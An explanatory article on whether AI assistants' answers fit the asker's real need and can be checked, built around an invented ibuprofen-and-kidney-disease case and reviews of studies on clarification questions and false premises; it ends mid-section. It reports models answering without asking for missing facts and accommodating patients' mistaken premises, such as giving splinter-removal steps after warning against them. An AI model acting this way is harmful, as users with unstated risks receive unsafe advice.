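# Whether AI answers fit the real question and can be checked by the person who asked

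## Two ways an answer can fail the person who asked

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in ordinary prose, often with links to web pages. An answer can fail the person who asked in two ways. It can address a different question from the one they needed answered, or it can contain an error they have no practical way to notice. A test for one failure can easily miss the other.

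In an invented case, a person with chronic kidney disease has a sore back and types "maximum daily dose of ibuprofen" into an assistant. The assistant replies that an adult should take no more than 1,200 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor directs otherwise, and it links to the label of a common brand. The link works and the figure is right. Haleon's *Advil Tablets Safety Information* gives a limit of six 200 mg tablets in 24 hours. But higher up on the same label, Haleon tells people with kidney disease to ask a doctor before using the drug.

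The warning matters because ibuprofen is an NSAID (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug). According to *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, from the US government's kidney disease institute (NIDDK), these painkillers can damage the kidneys over long use and can cause sudden injury in someone who is dehydrated or has low blood pressure. The National Kidney Foundation, an American charity, considers them usually safe for occasional use but advises people with chronic kidney disease to avoid them. Kidney Care UK gives the same advice and regards paracetamol at the standard dose as safe for kidney patients. This person needed an answer that gave no ibuprofen dose and told them not to take it until they had spoken to a doctor or pharmacist, and perhaps to ask about paracetamol.

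### Truth, support, fit and checking

A person's need is what they are trying to find out, decide or do, whether or not they have put it into words. The query is what they actually write to the assistant. Here the need is to relieve a sore back without harming the kidneys, and the query is a request for a number. Fit is how well an answer serves the need, rather than the literal query. The 1,200 mg answer lacks fit. "Contextual integrity" would be a natural name for fit, and that is all the phrase means here, but it is also the name of Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. As Shvartzshnaider and Duddu explain in *Position* (2025), that theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, in line with the norms of a social setting.

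The other three properties belong to claims, the single statements in an answer that someone could check one at a time. The first is whether the claim is true. The second is whether the cited source supports it, meaning that a person who reads the source would agree that the claim is there. A source can support a false claim. The third is how much time, effort and knowledge a given reader would need to find out whether the claim is true, which determines whether that reader can check it.

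Any one of the four can hold while the other three fail. Here are the original answer and four more invented ones, all given to the same person with kidney disease:

| Answer | True | Supported by its link | Fits the need | This reader can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The maximum is 1,200 mg in 24 hours," with a link to the brand's label | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Doctors have reported Kounis syndrome in people taking ibuprofen," with a link to a consumer label that has nothing about it | Yes | No | No | No |
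| "With this herbal extract anyone can double the dose," with a link to a page where the seller makes that claim | No | Yes | No | No |
| "An unpublished hospital audit found harm in half of kidney patients, so ask your pharmacist first," with a link to an unrelated page | No | No | Yes | No |
| "The maximum is ten 200 mg tablets in 24 hours," with a link to the brand's label | No | No | No | Yes |

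Kounis syndrome is an allergic reaction that narrows the arteries of the heart. The emc document *Boots Ibuprofen 400 mg Tablets* mentions reports of it in ibuprofen patients, but this is a British product document for health professionals, and a patient is unlikely to know about it. Anyone can open the seller's page and confirm that it makes the herbal claim, but finding out that the claim is false takes some knowledge of pharmacology. The hospital audit does not exist, but the advice based on it is sound. The ten-tablet answer is easy to check, since the person only has to look at the box to see that it is wrong, but it fails in every other respect.

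An ordinary answer can be true but unsupported. Suppose the assistant gave the correct maximum of 1,200 mg a day but linked to the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, the US drug regulator's general text for such labels. That text includes the kidney warning but gives no maximum, and it refers readers to the package for further directions. Whether an answer is true can also depend on how the assistant interprets the question. National Capital Poison Center's *Took too much ibuprofen?* gives two correct maximums, 1,200 mg a day over the counter and 3,200 mg a day on prescription, so an answer of 3,200 mg would be true only if the question was taken to be about prescription use.

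The first kind of failure, then, is a lack of fit. The second occurs when a claim is false and the person reading it cannot find that out with the effort they would realistically make. Checking the same sentence can take a patient much more effort than a pharmacist. For example, the British document rules out ibuprofen in "renal failure" and calls for caution in "renal impairment". A pharmacist knows the difference, but a patient may not know that "renal" refers to the kidneys.

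Support helps mainly with the second failure, because a good link makes an answer easier to check. It does much less for the first. In the ibuprofen case, the person can confirm the figure in seconds, and doing so may well make a dangerous answer look safer. Researchers score support with measures such as citation recall and citation precision, but a high score doesn't show that the answer fits the question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that long AI-written reports can be grounded in their cited evidence and still miss what the user needed.

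### How a need becomes a query

Librarians have long known people to leave out details like the kidneys when they ask a question. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians and information specialists, who ran searches for engineers, chemists and others. He wanted to know how they found out what someone was really after. In their stories, the first request often led to a different or much broader one. A request for an address from a directory turned into a search on molds. Someone who wanted to confirm that a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents, and a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation.

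Taylor describes four levels a question passes through before it reaches a librarian. The visceral need is the actual but unexpressed one, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. In the invented case, it is an aching back and some unease about pills. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head, such as "my back hurts, my kidneys are bad, what can I take?" At the third level, the formalized need, they can state the question concretely, asking whether ibuprofen is safe with kidney disease and at what dose. The compromised need is the question they put to the system, reworded to suit what they expect its files to provide. Someone used to search boxes expects a short factual phrase to work best, so they type "maximum daily dose of ibuprofen" and leave out their kidney disease.

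Taylor describes the librarian's skill as working back from the compromised question to the formalized one and, if possible, to the conscious one. The librarians he interviewed tried to learn the subject, the motive, the person's background, how the question related to the library's files, and what kind of answer the person would accept. He thought the motive was "probably the most critical", because people who cannot define what they want can usually explain why they want it. A librarian who asked what the ibuprofen was for would hear about the back, and a question or two about the person might well bring up the kidneys. One interviewee had little faith in written requests, which look clear but give the librarian no feedback. A typed query has the same weakness until the assistant asks a question back.

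All this is testimony from experienced librarians. Nobody had measured how often it happens, and Taylor wrote that there were no quantitative data on the process. He took the four levels from earlier work, not from the interviews, and he chose librarians whose clients tended to bring substantive questions. One of them advised being "eternally suspicious" even of the simplest request, which seems too strong as a general rule, since many people who ask for an address presumably need only the address. But the interviews do show that a clear, specific, answerable question can come from someone who needs something else.

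In Taylor's account, the person knows the missing fact but leaves it out. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) later argued in *ASK for Information Retrieval* that people often cannot supply it. ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge". A person in this state recognizes that they don't know enough to solve a problem, but they generally cannot specify what would fill the gap because they don't know what is missing.

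Belkin and his co-authors aimed this argument at the search systems of their day, which worked by "best match", returning the documents whose descriptions most resembled the request. This method assumes that users can specify what they need and that the request is a sketch of the ideal document. But a query reflects what the user doesn't know, so there is little reason to expect it to resemble a document, which sets out what its author knows. In the ibuprofen case, the closest match to the query is a page about maximum doses, but the page that would help is about kidneys.

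In their design study, the researchers judged that best-match retrieval seemed suitable for the needs of only two of the 35 people. That proportion deserves little weight because the study was small and the judgment was intuitive. Their argument still leads to their proposal, which is to let people describe their problem instead of asking them to name the information that would solve it.

Real patients have gaps of this kind. Kidney Care UK quotes a man named Chris who learned only after his kidney transplant that NSAIDs could have been damaging his kidneys. Before that, he would have had no reason to mention his kidneys when asking about a painkiller. One good question may be enough to recover the missing fact from someone who knows the risk and leaves it out. But more careful wording would not have helped someone in Chris's position, so whoever answers has to raise the subject first.

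### How an assistant produces a cited answer

An assistant with web search combines a language model, which generates text, with a search service the model can call. The model decides whether to search. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the model searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge, such as established facts, is enough. A question about a standard drug dose could fall into either category. If the model doesn't search, the answer comes from its training, not from a retrieved page.

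When the model does search, it often sends the search engine different words from the user's. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries. In its example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send narrower queries after reviewing the first results. In Taylor's terms, the person had already compromised the question before ChatGPT rewrote it.

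Rewriting can also add context that the user left out of the question. If a user has memory switched on and has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, ChatGPT may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in that city. It could likewise add kidney disease to a search about ibuprofen, if the user had once mentioned the disease and the model treated it as relevant.

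The results then go into the model's context window, the text it works from while it writes. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can first write and run code that filters the results, so that only material relevant to the request gets through. If the query asks only about maximum doses, the filter could keep the dosage line of a drug label and discard the kidney warning just above it. The model may search again after reading the results. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and some comparisons take ten or more.

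Finally, the model writes the answer, with citations. In Anthropic's tool, each citation includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. In Anthropic's own example, the answer says that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The excerpt, from Wikipedia, confirms the date but ends partway through a list of his professions, before any mention of a birthplace. The page may mention Petoskey, but a reader has to open it to find out. Similarly, the six-tablet limit on the ibuprofen label fits into 150 characters, but the kidney warning is in another part of the text, so an excerpt could show the limit without the warning.

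Some systems add citations only after the report is written. Anthropic has described a research system in which a separate agent, a model with its own assigned task, goes through the finished report and the collected documents to find where citations belong. Matching sentences to sources is then a separate step, which can go wrong even when the research went well. OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check that it supports the answer.

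None of these steps ties the quality of the prose to the truth of the content. A language model builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on the text so far. Grammar, tone and the general shape of a dosage instruction are highly regular across the text it learned from, so it gets them right almost every time. A particular number is easier to get wrong, and "do not exceed 10 tablets in 24 hours" reads as smoothly as the correct version with a 6. Retrieving the label makes the 6 more likely, because the figure is then in the context window, but a mistaken 10 would still read just as smoothly. Readers have had reason to treat fluent writing on a technical subject as a rough sign of knowledge, because human authors have usually needed some acquaintance with the subject to produce it, but a language model writes just as fluently about things it has wrong.

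## Questions that leave out what the answer depends on

"Who played Annie?" has several right answers, because different actresses took the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives it as an example of an ambiguous query, one that a reader can take as more than one question. "Maximum daily dose of ibuprofen" is an underspecified query, one that leaves out information the assistant needs to answer well. Nearly everyone would read it the same way, but the right answer for the person asking depends on how well their kidneys work, which the query doesn't mention.

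Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that underspecification is harder to notice than ambiguity. Rereading an ambiguous query can reveal its competing meanings, but nothing in the wording of an underspecified one shows that a fact is missing. The user can rarely tell what the model lacks and, as Belkin and his co-authors argued, may not know that the fact matters. The model can assume an ordinary value, such as healthy kidneys, and write a confident answer that never mentions the assumption.

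The model's guess is often right, which makes the missing information even harder to notice. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model multiple-choice questions about patients but included only part of each case. It answered 58% to 69% correctly, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full case. Anyone who scored only the final answers would think the model did fairly well without the missing facts.

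The same researchers asked models how many facts were missing from a set of logic puzzles. The models almost never replied that nothing was missing, but when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, and no model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time. In longer exchanges, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. The puzzle results probably overstate the models' ability, since asking how much is missing gives them a hint that ordinary users don't.

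In practice, the categories of ambiguous and underspecified questions overlap. Su and Cardie count "Who was the president?" as ambiguous, but it could equally be called underspecified, since it lacks a year. Either way, the assistant needs to judge whether knowing more would change its answer.

### Ask, assume or guess

An assistant that faces such a gap can ask the user, answer under a stated assumption, or guess silently. Suppose a query has two readings, which the assistant considers 70% and 30% likely. If answering the wrong one wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes one minute, asking is better, because guessing the likelier reading would waste three minutes on average.

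If the assistant picks the likelier reading without asking, the user loses ten minutes in 30% of cases, or three minutes on average. If it asks, and the reply makes the meaning clear, the user loses one minute. Asking therefore saves two minutes on average. It would stop saving time if the chance of a wrong guess fell below 10%, or if the user could recover from a wrong answer in less than about three minutes.

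Stating an assumption can take less of the user's time than either asking a question first or guessing silently. Suppose the assumption takes six seconds to read, and the 30% of users who meant the less likely reading lose two minutes instead of ten if they see that it is wrong. If all of them notice, the average time lost is 0.1 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.7 minutes. If only half of them notice, the average rises to 1.9 minutes, which is worse than asking but still better than a silent guess.

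Few people who type the ibuprofen query are likely to have kidney disease, but the harm to those who do could be serious. Even if only one in a hundred had it, a question that took each person a minute to answer would be worthwhile if it spared that one person harm equivalent to more than a hundred minutes. The other 99 would gain nothing from answering, though. A sentence saying that the dose is for adults with healthy kidneys takes only a few seconds to read and gives much of the same protection, provided that the person with kidney disease knows they have it.

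Decision theorists call the general quantity the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for a question roughly as follows:

*Value of asking = average over possible replies of (best expected outcome, given the reply) − best expected outcome without asking*

In the example, the reply cuts the expected loss from three minutes to zero, so the question saves an expected three minutes and takes one minute to ask. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question valuable. If someone requests a picture of a family at breakfast, an assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both details are unknown, but if the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more.

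*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a working method. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists and weights the possible intentions behind a request, then simulates how the user would reply to a question and how much that reply would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the question and the reply, is better than that of acting at once. On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked.

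REVOIR takes into account that the user can correct a wrong answer afterwards. When corrections took little effort, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. This is sensible for a restaurant suggestion but fails for the ibuprofen dose, where the user sees nothing to correct. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply, asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

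An assistant can sometimes find missing information without asking the user. It might learn which year's tax rules apply by searching, but a web search won't show whether the user has kidney disease. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the choice between searching and asking also depends on how many tasks need the same person's attention. Searching on one task leaves the person free to help with another, but it takes up the agent's time, and a failed search doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed.

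### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

Deep research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. A bad guess by one of these agents can waste a lot of time, because the user may find out what went wrong only after reading the whole report. To measure the harm from such guesses, Wen and colleagues built a test called UNDERSPEC-DR, published in October 2026, starting with queries that real people had written.

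Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. If a report fell short, they rewrote the query and tried again until they were satisfied. This gave 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as the criteria for a comparison). About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

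The 176 pairs don't show how often people leave things out, since they come from three people and only from queries that had already failed. The final queries also came after the researchers had read at least one report, so some of the added terms may have come from those reports. In that case, the person could not have supplied them at the start.

Next, the team took questions from three collections used to test research agents and had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, remove information from them. One version lost its scope, another had its technical terms replaced with vague ones, a third lost its preferences, and a fourth combined all of these changes that applied. Two of the researchers checked the results by hand. When the team applied the same procedure to the real final queries, another model could distinguish the machine-cut versions from the first queries people had written with only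 58% and 54% accuracy in two runs, where guessing would give 50%.

Three agents answered the complete and cut queries: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. For each type of cut, Wen and colleagues calculated the change in quality as

*Δ = average of [S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q)]*

Here *q* is the complete query, *q′* is the cut version, *a* is the agent's answer and *S* is the score. Both answers are scored against the complete query, the *q* after each semicolon, even though the agent saw only the cut version in one case. This comes much closer to measuring fit than scoring the answer to *q′* against *q′*, which could give a broad report full marks for answering a broad question.

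One test question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu scored 0.83 out of 1 on the full question. When the mention of tonsils was removed, it wrote mostly about people coughing up blood and scored 0.42. In another question, the name of a fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, was replaced with "a fungus". The report then covered other species too, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

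The average scores fell in all nine combinations of agent and question set when everything was cut, and every fall was statistically significant:

| Agent | ResearchQA, complete → cut | ScholarQA-Bench, complete → cut | DeepResearch Bench, complete → cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

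These losses of 26% to 65% probably overstate the usual harm, because most of the real first queries lacked only one kind of information. Removing only the scope or only the terminology still lowered scores significantly for every agent on ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, but mostly not on ScholarQA-Bench. Missing preferences generally mattered less. Some omissions did no harm. For example, when the words about severity were removed from a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu still got full marks because it covered severe cases anyway.

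Citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, hardly changed. With everything cut, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues go too far in concluding that underspecified queries do not lead to more hallucination, because a non-significant result means only that the test didn't detect a change. To rule out a drop of, say, five points, they would need a confidence interval that excluded it. They also scored citations on only two of the three question sets and for only two of the three agents, since Tongyi's reports had no explicit citations. Still, citation precision changed much less than fit did.

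The agents' searches suggest how this happens. When the user's query left out details, fewer of the agents' search words came from that query and more came from no source the researchers could trace, which suggests that the model was filling in details from its training. The agents also jumped between parts of the topic more often instead of narrowing their search.

The agents rarely asked for clarification. On the fully cut ResearchQA queries, DR Tulu did so in 0.2% of runs, Tongyi in 1.2% and GPT-5.4 in 18.1%. In 74.3% of its runs, GPT-5.4 gave no sign that anything was missing. Nobody had told the agents that a query might be incomplete, and DR Tulu didn't support follow-up messages, so a clarifying question from DR Tulu would have served little purpose.

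Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four types of cut, these runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. Stating assumptions may not be the cause, because, as the researchers suggest, agents may overlook mainly the mild gaps, where a guess is easy. The score also doesn't measure how a stated assumption helps the reader. Someone who wanted to know about *Duddingtonia flagrans* can tell from a stated assumption that the report is about other fungi, and can ask again.

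### Too few questions and too many

A model may fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't detect the ambiguity in a question, or it may detect the ambiguity and answer anyway. To tell these cases apart, Su and Cardie (May 2026) gave ten models 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models had to answer the questions in one setting and say whether they were ambiguous in another.

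Most models correctly labeled about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they had to answer the same questions, they nearly always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but in at most about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but the models became even less likely to ask. An assistant with web search is in much the same position, because the question looks answerable once the assistant has found a page that gives a dose.

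Models do ask about ambiguity less often than they recognize it, but the gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct labels probably came from overusing the label. The instructions in the answering test told them to answer directly, which discourages questions. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much less capable than today's. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap, because people who rate responses tend to reward an answer over a question, but they didn't test this.

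Newer models differ a good deal from one another. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (February 2026) released 285 versions of long office, coding and tool-use tasks for agents, with information removed, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered, instead of relying on someone's opinion. They then let the agents question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details.

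On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 percentage points, to 74% for GPT-5.2 and 71% for Sonnet, where success meant completing the task in at least one of three attempts. But GPT-5.2 asked too many questions on these tasks. It asked many more than Sonnet for the same improvement, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet's.

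In the coding tasks, though, the model that asked questions most often did best. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in only 11% and stayed at 79%, although it had solved 96% of the original tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A low number of questions can reflect either good judgment or a failure to notice missing information, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

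Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase can do more harm than leaving the detail out. Agents told to use "the file" often picked one confidently, but when the detail was deleted altogether, they sometimes detected that it was missing. "Maximum daily dose" may have a similar effect, since it sounds like a complete question.

Agents adjust how many questions they ask based on what they are told about the user. When the instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so Sonnet asked less than half as many questions and lost about a third of the benefit. Whether this is a good trade depends on the value of the executive's time, which the experiment didn't measure.

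### Guessing what someone really wants to know

A colleague who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" may also want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. An assistant might work that out and answer both questions without asking a follow-up question. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *AURA* (June 2026). Their system writes down the literal request and the needs that may lie behind it, then scores the gap between them from 0 to 1. The score sets how many facts the system may look up before it answers.

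The test took place in a simulated town with five characters, whose moods, plans and availability were hidden but could be looked up. On 100 queries, AURA, which first infers the unstated need, scored 0.804 out of 1 for covering that need. An agent with the same tools but no inference step scored 0.733, and one that used only what was in plain view scored 0.223. So most of the improvement came from being able to look things up, and a smaller part came from the inference step.

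The same small model, GPT-4o mini, both wrote the answers and judged them, so it may have favored its own idea of what the user wanted. The gain also appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen-plus ran the system, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole gain. But eight human raters who compared AURA's answers with those of the agent without the inference step saw no clear advantage, and they rated AURA significantly lower on factual accuracy. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that more of their content was unsupported by what AURA had looked up.

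AURA's detailed reasoning about needs mattered less than its designers had intended. A simpler version, which used the gap score only to limit the number of look-ups, did better, at 0.827. The score was useful for deciding whether to look further but poor at predicting how much that would help, since queries with higher gap scores gained less from the system.

The town also made the problem easier than it usually is, because every hidden need followed from known rules and every missing fact was in a place the system could search. If a user with kidney disease has never mentioned it, an assistant can only guess that kidney disease may be relevant, and it still has to ask or include a warning.

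### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Most of this research tests models alone or with simulated users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be relevant.

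The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected responses until each group had produced 600.

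Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

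Some of the loss occurred because users left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues sampled, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had all the facts on the page in front of them, mixed with irrelevant details about the patient's life, so they hadn't forgotten what they left out. They may not have known which symptoms mattered, a problem that doctors deal with by interviewing the patient.

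More of the loss happened between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they worked alone but about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Conversations raised an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Better questions from the assistant would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

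Some errors came from the models themselves. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to get emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The exact percentages are dated because the data are from August to October 2024, and current models are far stronger. A model that interviews the user well might close much of the gap, but higher medical exam scores are weak evidence that a model would do so. In this study, a model's exam performance was largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain may describe it better or worse than they did.

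Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about LHAW and REVOIR, which put all their questions to simulated users. Real people may skim, misunderstand or give up, whereas a simulated user reads every question and replies to the point.

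### Training models to ask

Models can learn to ask better questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the expert advice and format requirements from professional writing tasks and let a small model ask a simulated expert up to five questions. During training, the model earned a reward whenever a question drew out hidden information. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the exchange. The documents met 65% of the requirements on average when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 50% when the same model asked them before training. When the model was trained on invented example conversations instead, the average fell to 46%.

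Pranav M R and colleagues used a similar approach to train a small model to ask about missing details. They took very detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. They then rewarded the model for the share of the removed details that it recovered. In 456 sessions, 76 participants used the assistants to recreate a reference image. They got significantly closer to the image with the trained version than with the untrained one, while answering fewer questions and spending less time.

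So the benefit of well-chosen questions can carry over from simulated users to real ones, at least for pictures. However, the participants could compare the result with a target image. A patient who asks about ibuprofen can say whether they have kidney disease, but has no correct answer to compare the reply with.

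## Questions that rest on a mistake

Someone who asks how far they should live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation wrongly assumes that the radiation is harmful, and any distance an assistant gave would confirm that assumption. *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2025) uses this question to illustrate misinformation that people take for granted in a query instead of stating outright. Such a mistaken assumption is called a false premise. Redirection means correcting the premise and addressing the need behind the question instead of answering it as asked.

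A person can also have the facts right and ask for help with a solution that won't solve their problem. Programmers call this the XY problem, because the person asks about X, their chosen fix, when they need help with Y. In an example from *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a driver asks how to install a louder car stereo when the real problem is a terrifying rattle from the engine. LLM-Coding's *XY Problem* traces the term to online help channels in the early 2000s and advises helpers to ask about the underlying goal when a question is strange or overly specific.

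An assistant can check a false premise against a source, but the stereo question contains no false statement, and a page on car audio would answer it. The assistant would have to know the driver's goal to see that this answer is useless, and the driver hasn't mentioned it. In practice, a question often has both problems, because a bad plan tends to rest on a wrong belief.

Specialists make these mistakes too. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 questions that language-processing researchers had asked about papers in their own field and that couldn't be answered from those papers. A quarter contained a false premise. The share among all expert questions is presumably much lower, since the sample included only unanswerable ones.

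### Questions that doctors chose not to answer

Doctors learn in training to redirect patients. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected real cases of this by comparing the question a patient asked with the question the doctor answered. They started with about 51,000 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply to the public, and kept 33,090 after removing posts that were very short, had been edited later or seemed to depend on a photo.

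For each exchange, GPT-5 then wrote one-sentence summaries of the patient's question and the question that the doctor's reply addressed, and compared the two. An exchange counted as redirection only if the questions differed, the doctor rejected the patient's premise, and the reply didn't reasonably answer the original question. GPT-5 also listed the assumptions that the doctor had corrected. This produced 1,415 candidates. The team discarded 312 of them, mostly because the doctor seemed to be responding to something outside the post, which left 1,103.

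That is about 3% of the exchanges, and it probably understates how often doctors redirect. A doctor on the team read 60 of the exchanges that GPT-5 had not flagged and found one missed case. Sambara and colleagues call this a false negative rate of under 2%, but at that rate GPT-5 would have missed about 530 cases among the roughly 31,700 exchanges it didn't flag, or a third of the true total. A sample of 60 is too small for a reliable estimate. The strict definition also excludes exchanges in which the doctor corrected a premise and then answered the question.

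The researchers put 100 of the patients' questions to five models and scored each response separately on whether it addressed at least one of the false assumptions and whether it accommodated them by supplying what the patient had asked for. Doctors wrote a separate test of accommodation for each question, such as whether the response describes how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed with two doctors on 93% of the labels they checked.

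| Model | Addressed a false assumption (higher is better) | Accommodated the false assumptions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27b | 71% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |

The two scores overlap a great deal. If GPT-5 addressed an assumption in 88 of 100 responses and accommodated one in 73, it must have done both in at least 61. For Claude Opus 4.5, the minimum is 38. These figures rule out the simple explanation that the models failed to detect the false premise. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

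### Warning against a step and then explaining it

In one example, which the researchers modeled on real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is now red, and she asks how best to remove the splinter she thinks is in it. Foot infections can become serious quickly in people with diabetes, so she needs someone to examine the toe that day. GPT-5 explained this and told her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, swollen or warm. It then wrote, "That said, here's how to approach this safely" and gave her steps for removing it.

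The patient had already written that her toe was red, so the warning applied to her and the instructions after it did not, but the response left her to work that out. A warning followed by instructions would suit a leaflet, since many of its readers have healthy toes.

To test whether knowing the mistakes would fix this, Sambara and colleagues gave each model the list of false assumptions that the real doctor had corrected. GPT-5 then addressed at least one in every response but still accommodated them in 60%. Claude Opus 4.5 addressed them in 99% and accommodated them in 33%. So recognizing a false premise and withholding an answer based on it are partly separate abilities, and the models struggle mostly with the second.

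Like Su and Cardie, the researchers suspect that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this either. It would explain why, in three of the ten GPT-5 responses they read that contained a correction, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text and the rest answered the original question.

Two more realistic remedies had mixed results. Telling the models to identify false assumptions before responding reduced accommodation from 74% to 52% for Llama, but only from 73% to 72% for GPT-5. Supplying five relevant medical passages with each question reduced accommodation for every model, but it also made every model less likely to address the mistake. MedGemma's rate of addressing it fell from 71% to 36%. Passages retrieved for a question about splinters mostly discuss splinters, which may give an assistant less reason to question the patient's focus on them.

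The accommodation score is strict, so a response that insists on urgent care but adds one line about tweezers fails in the same way as one with a full set of instructions. People may well skip a caution and follow the steps, as the doctors on the team feared, but the study tested only models and didn't measure what patients would do after reading either response.

### How firmly the person states the mistake

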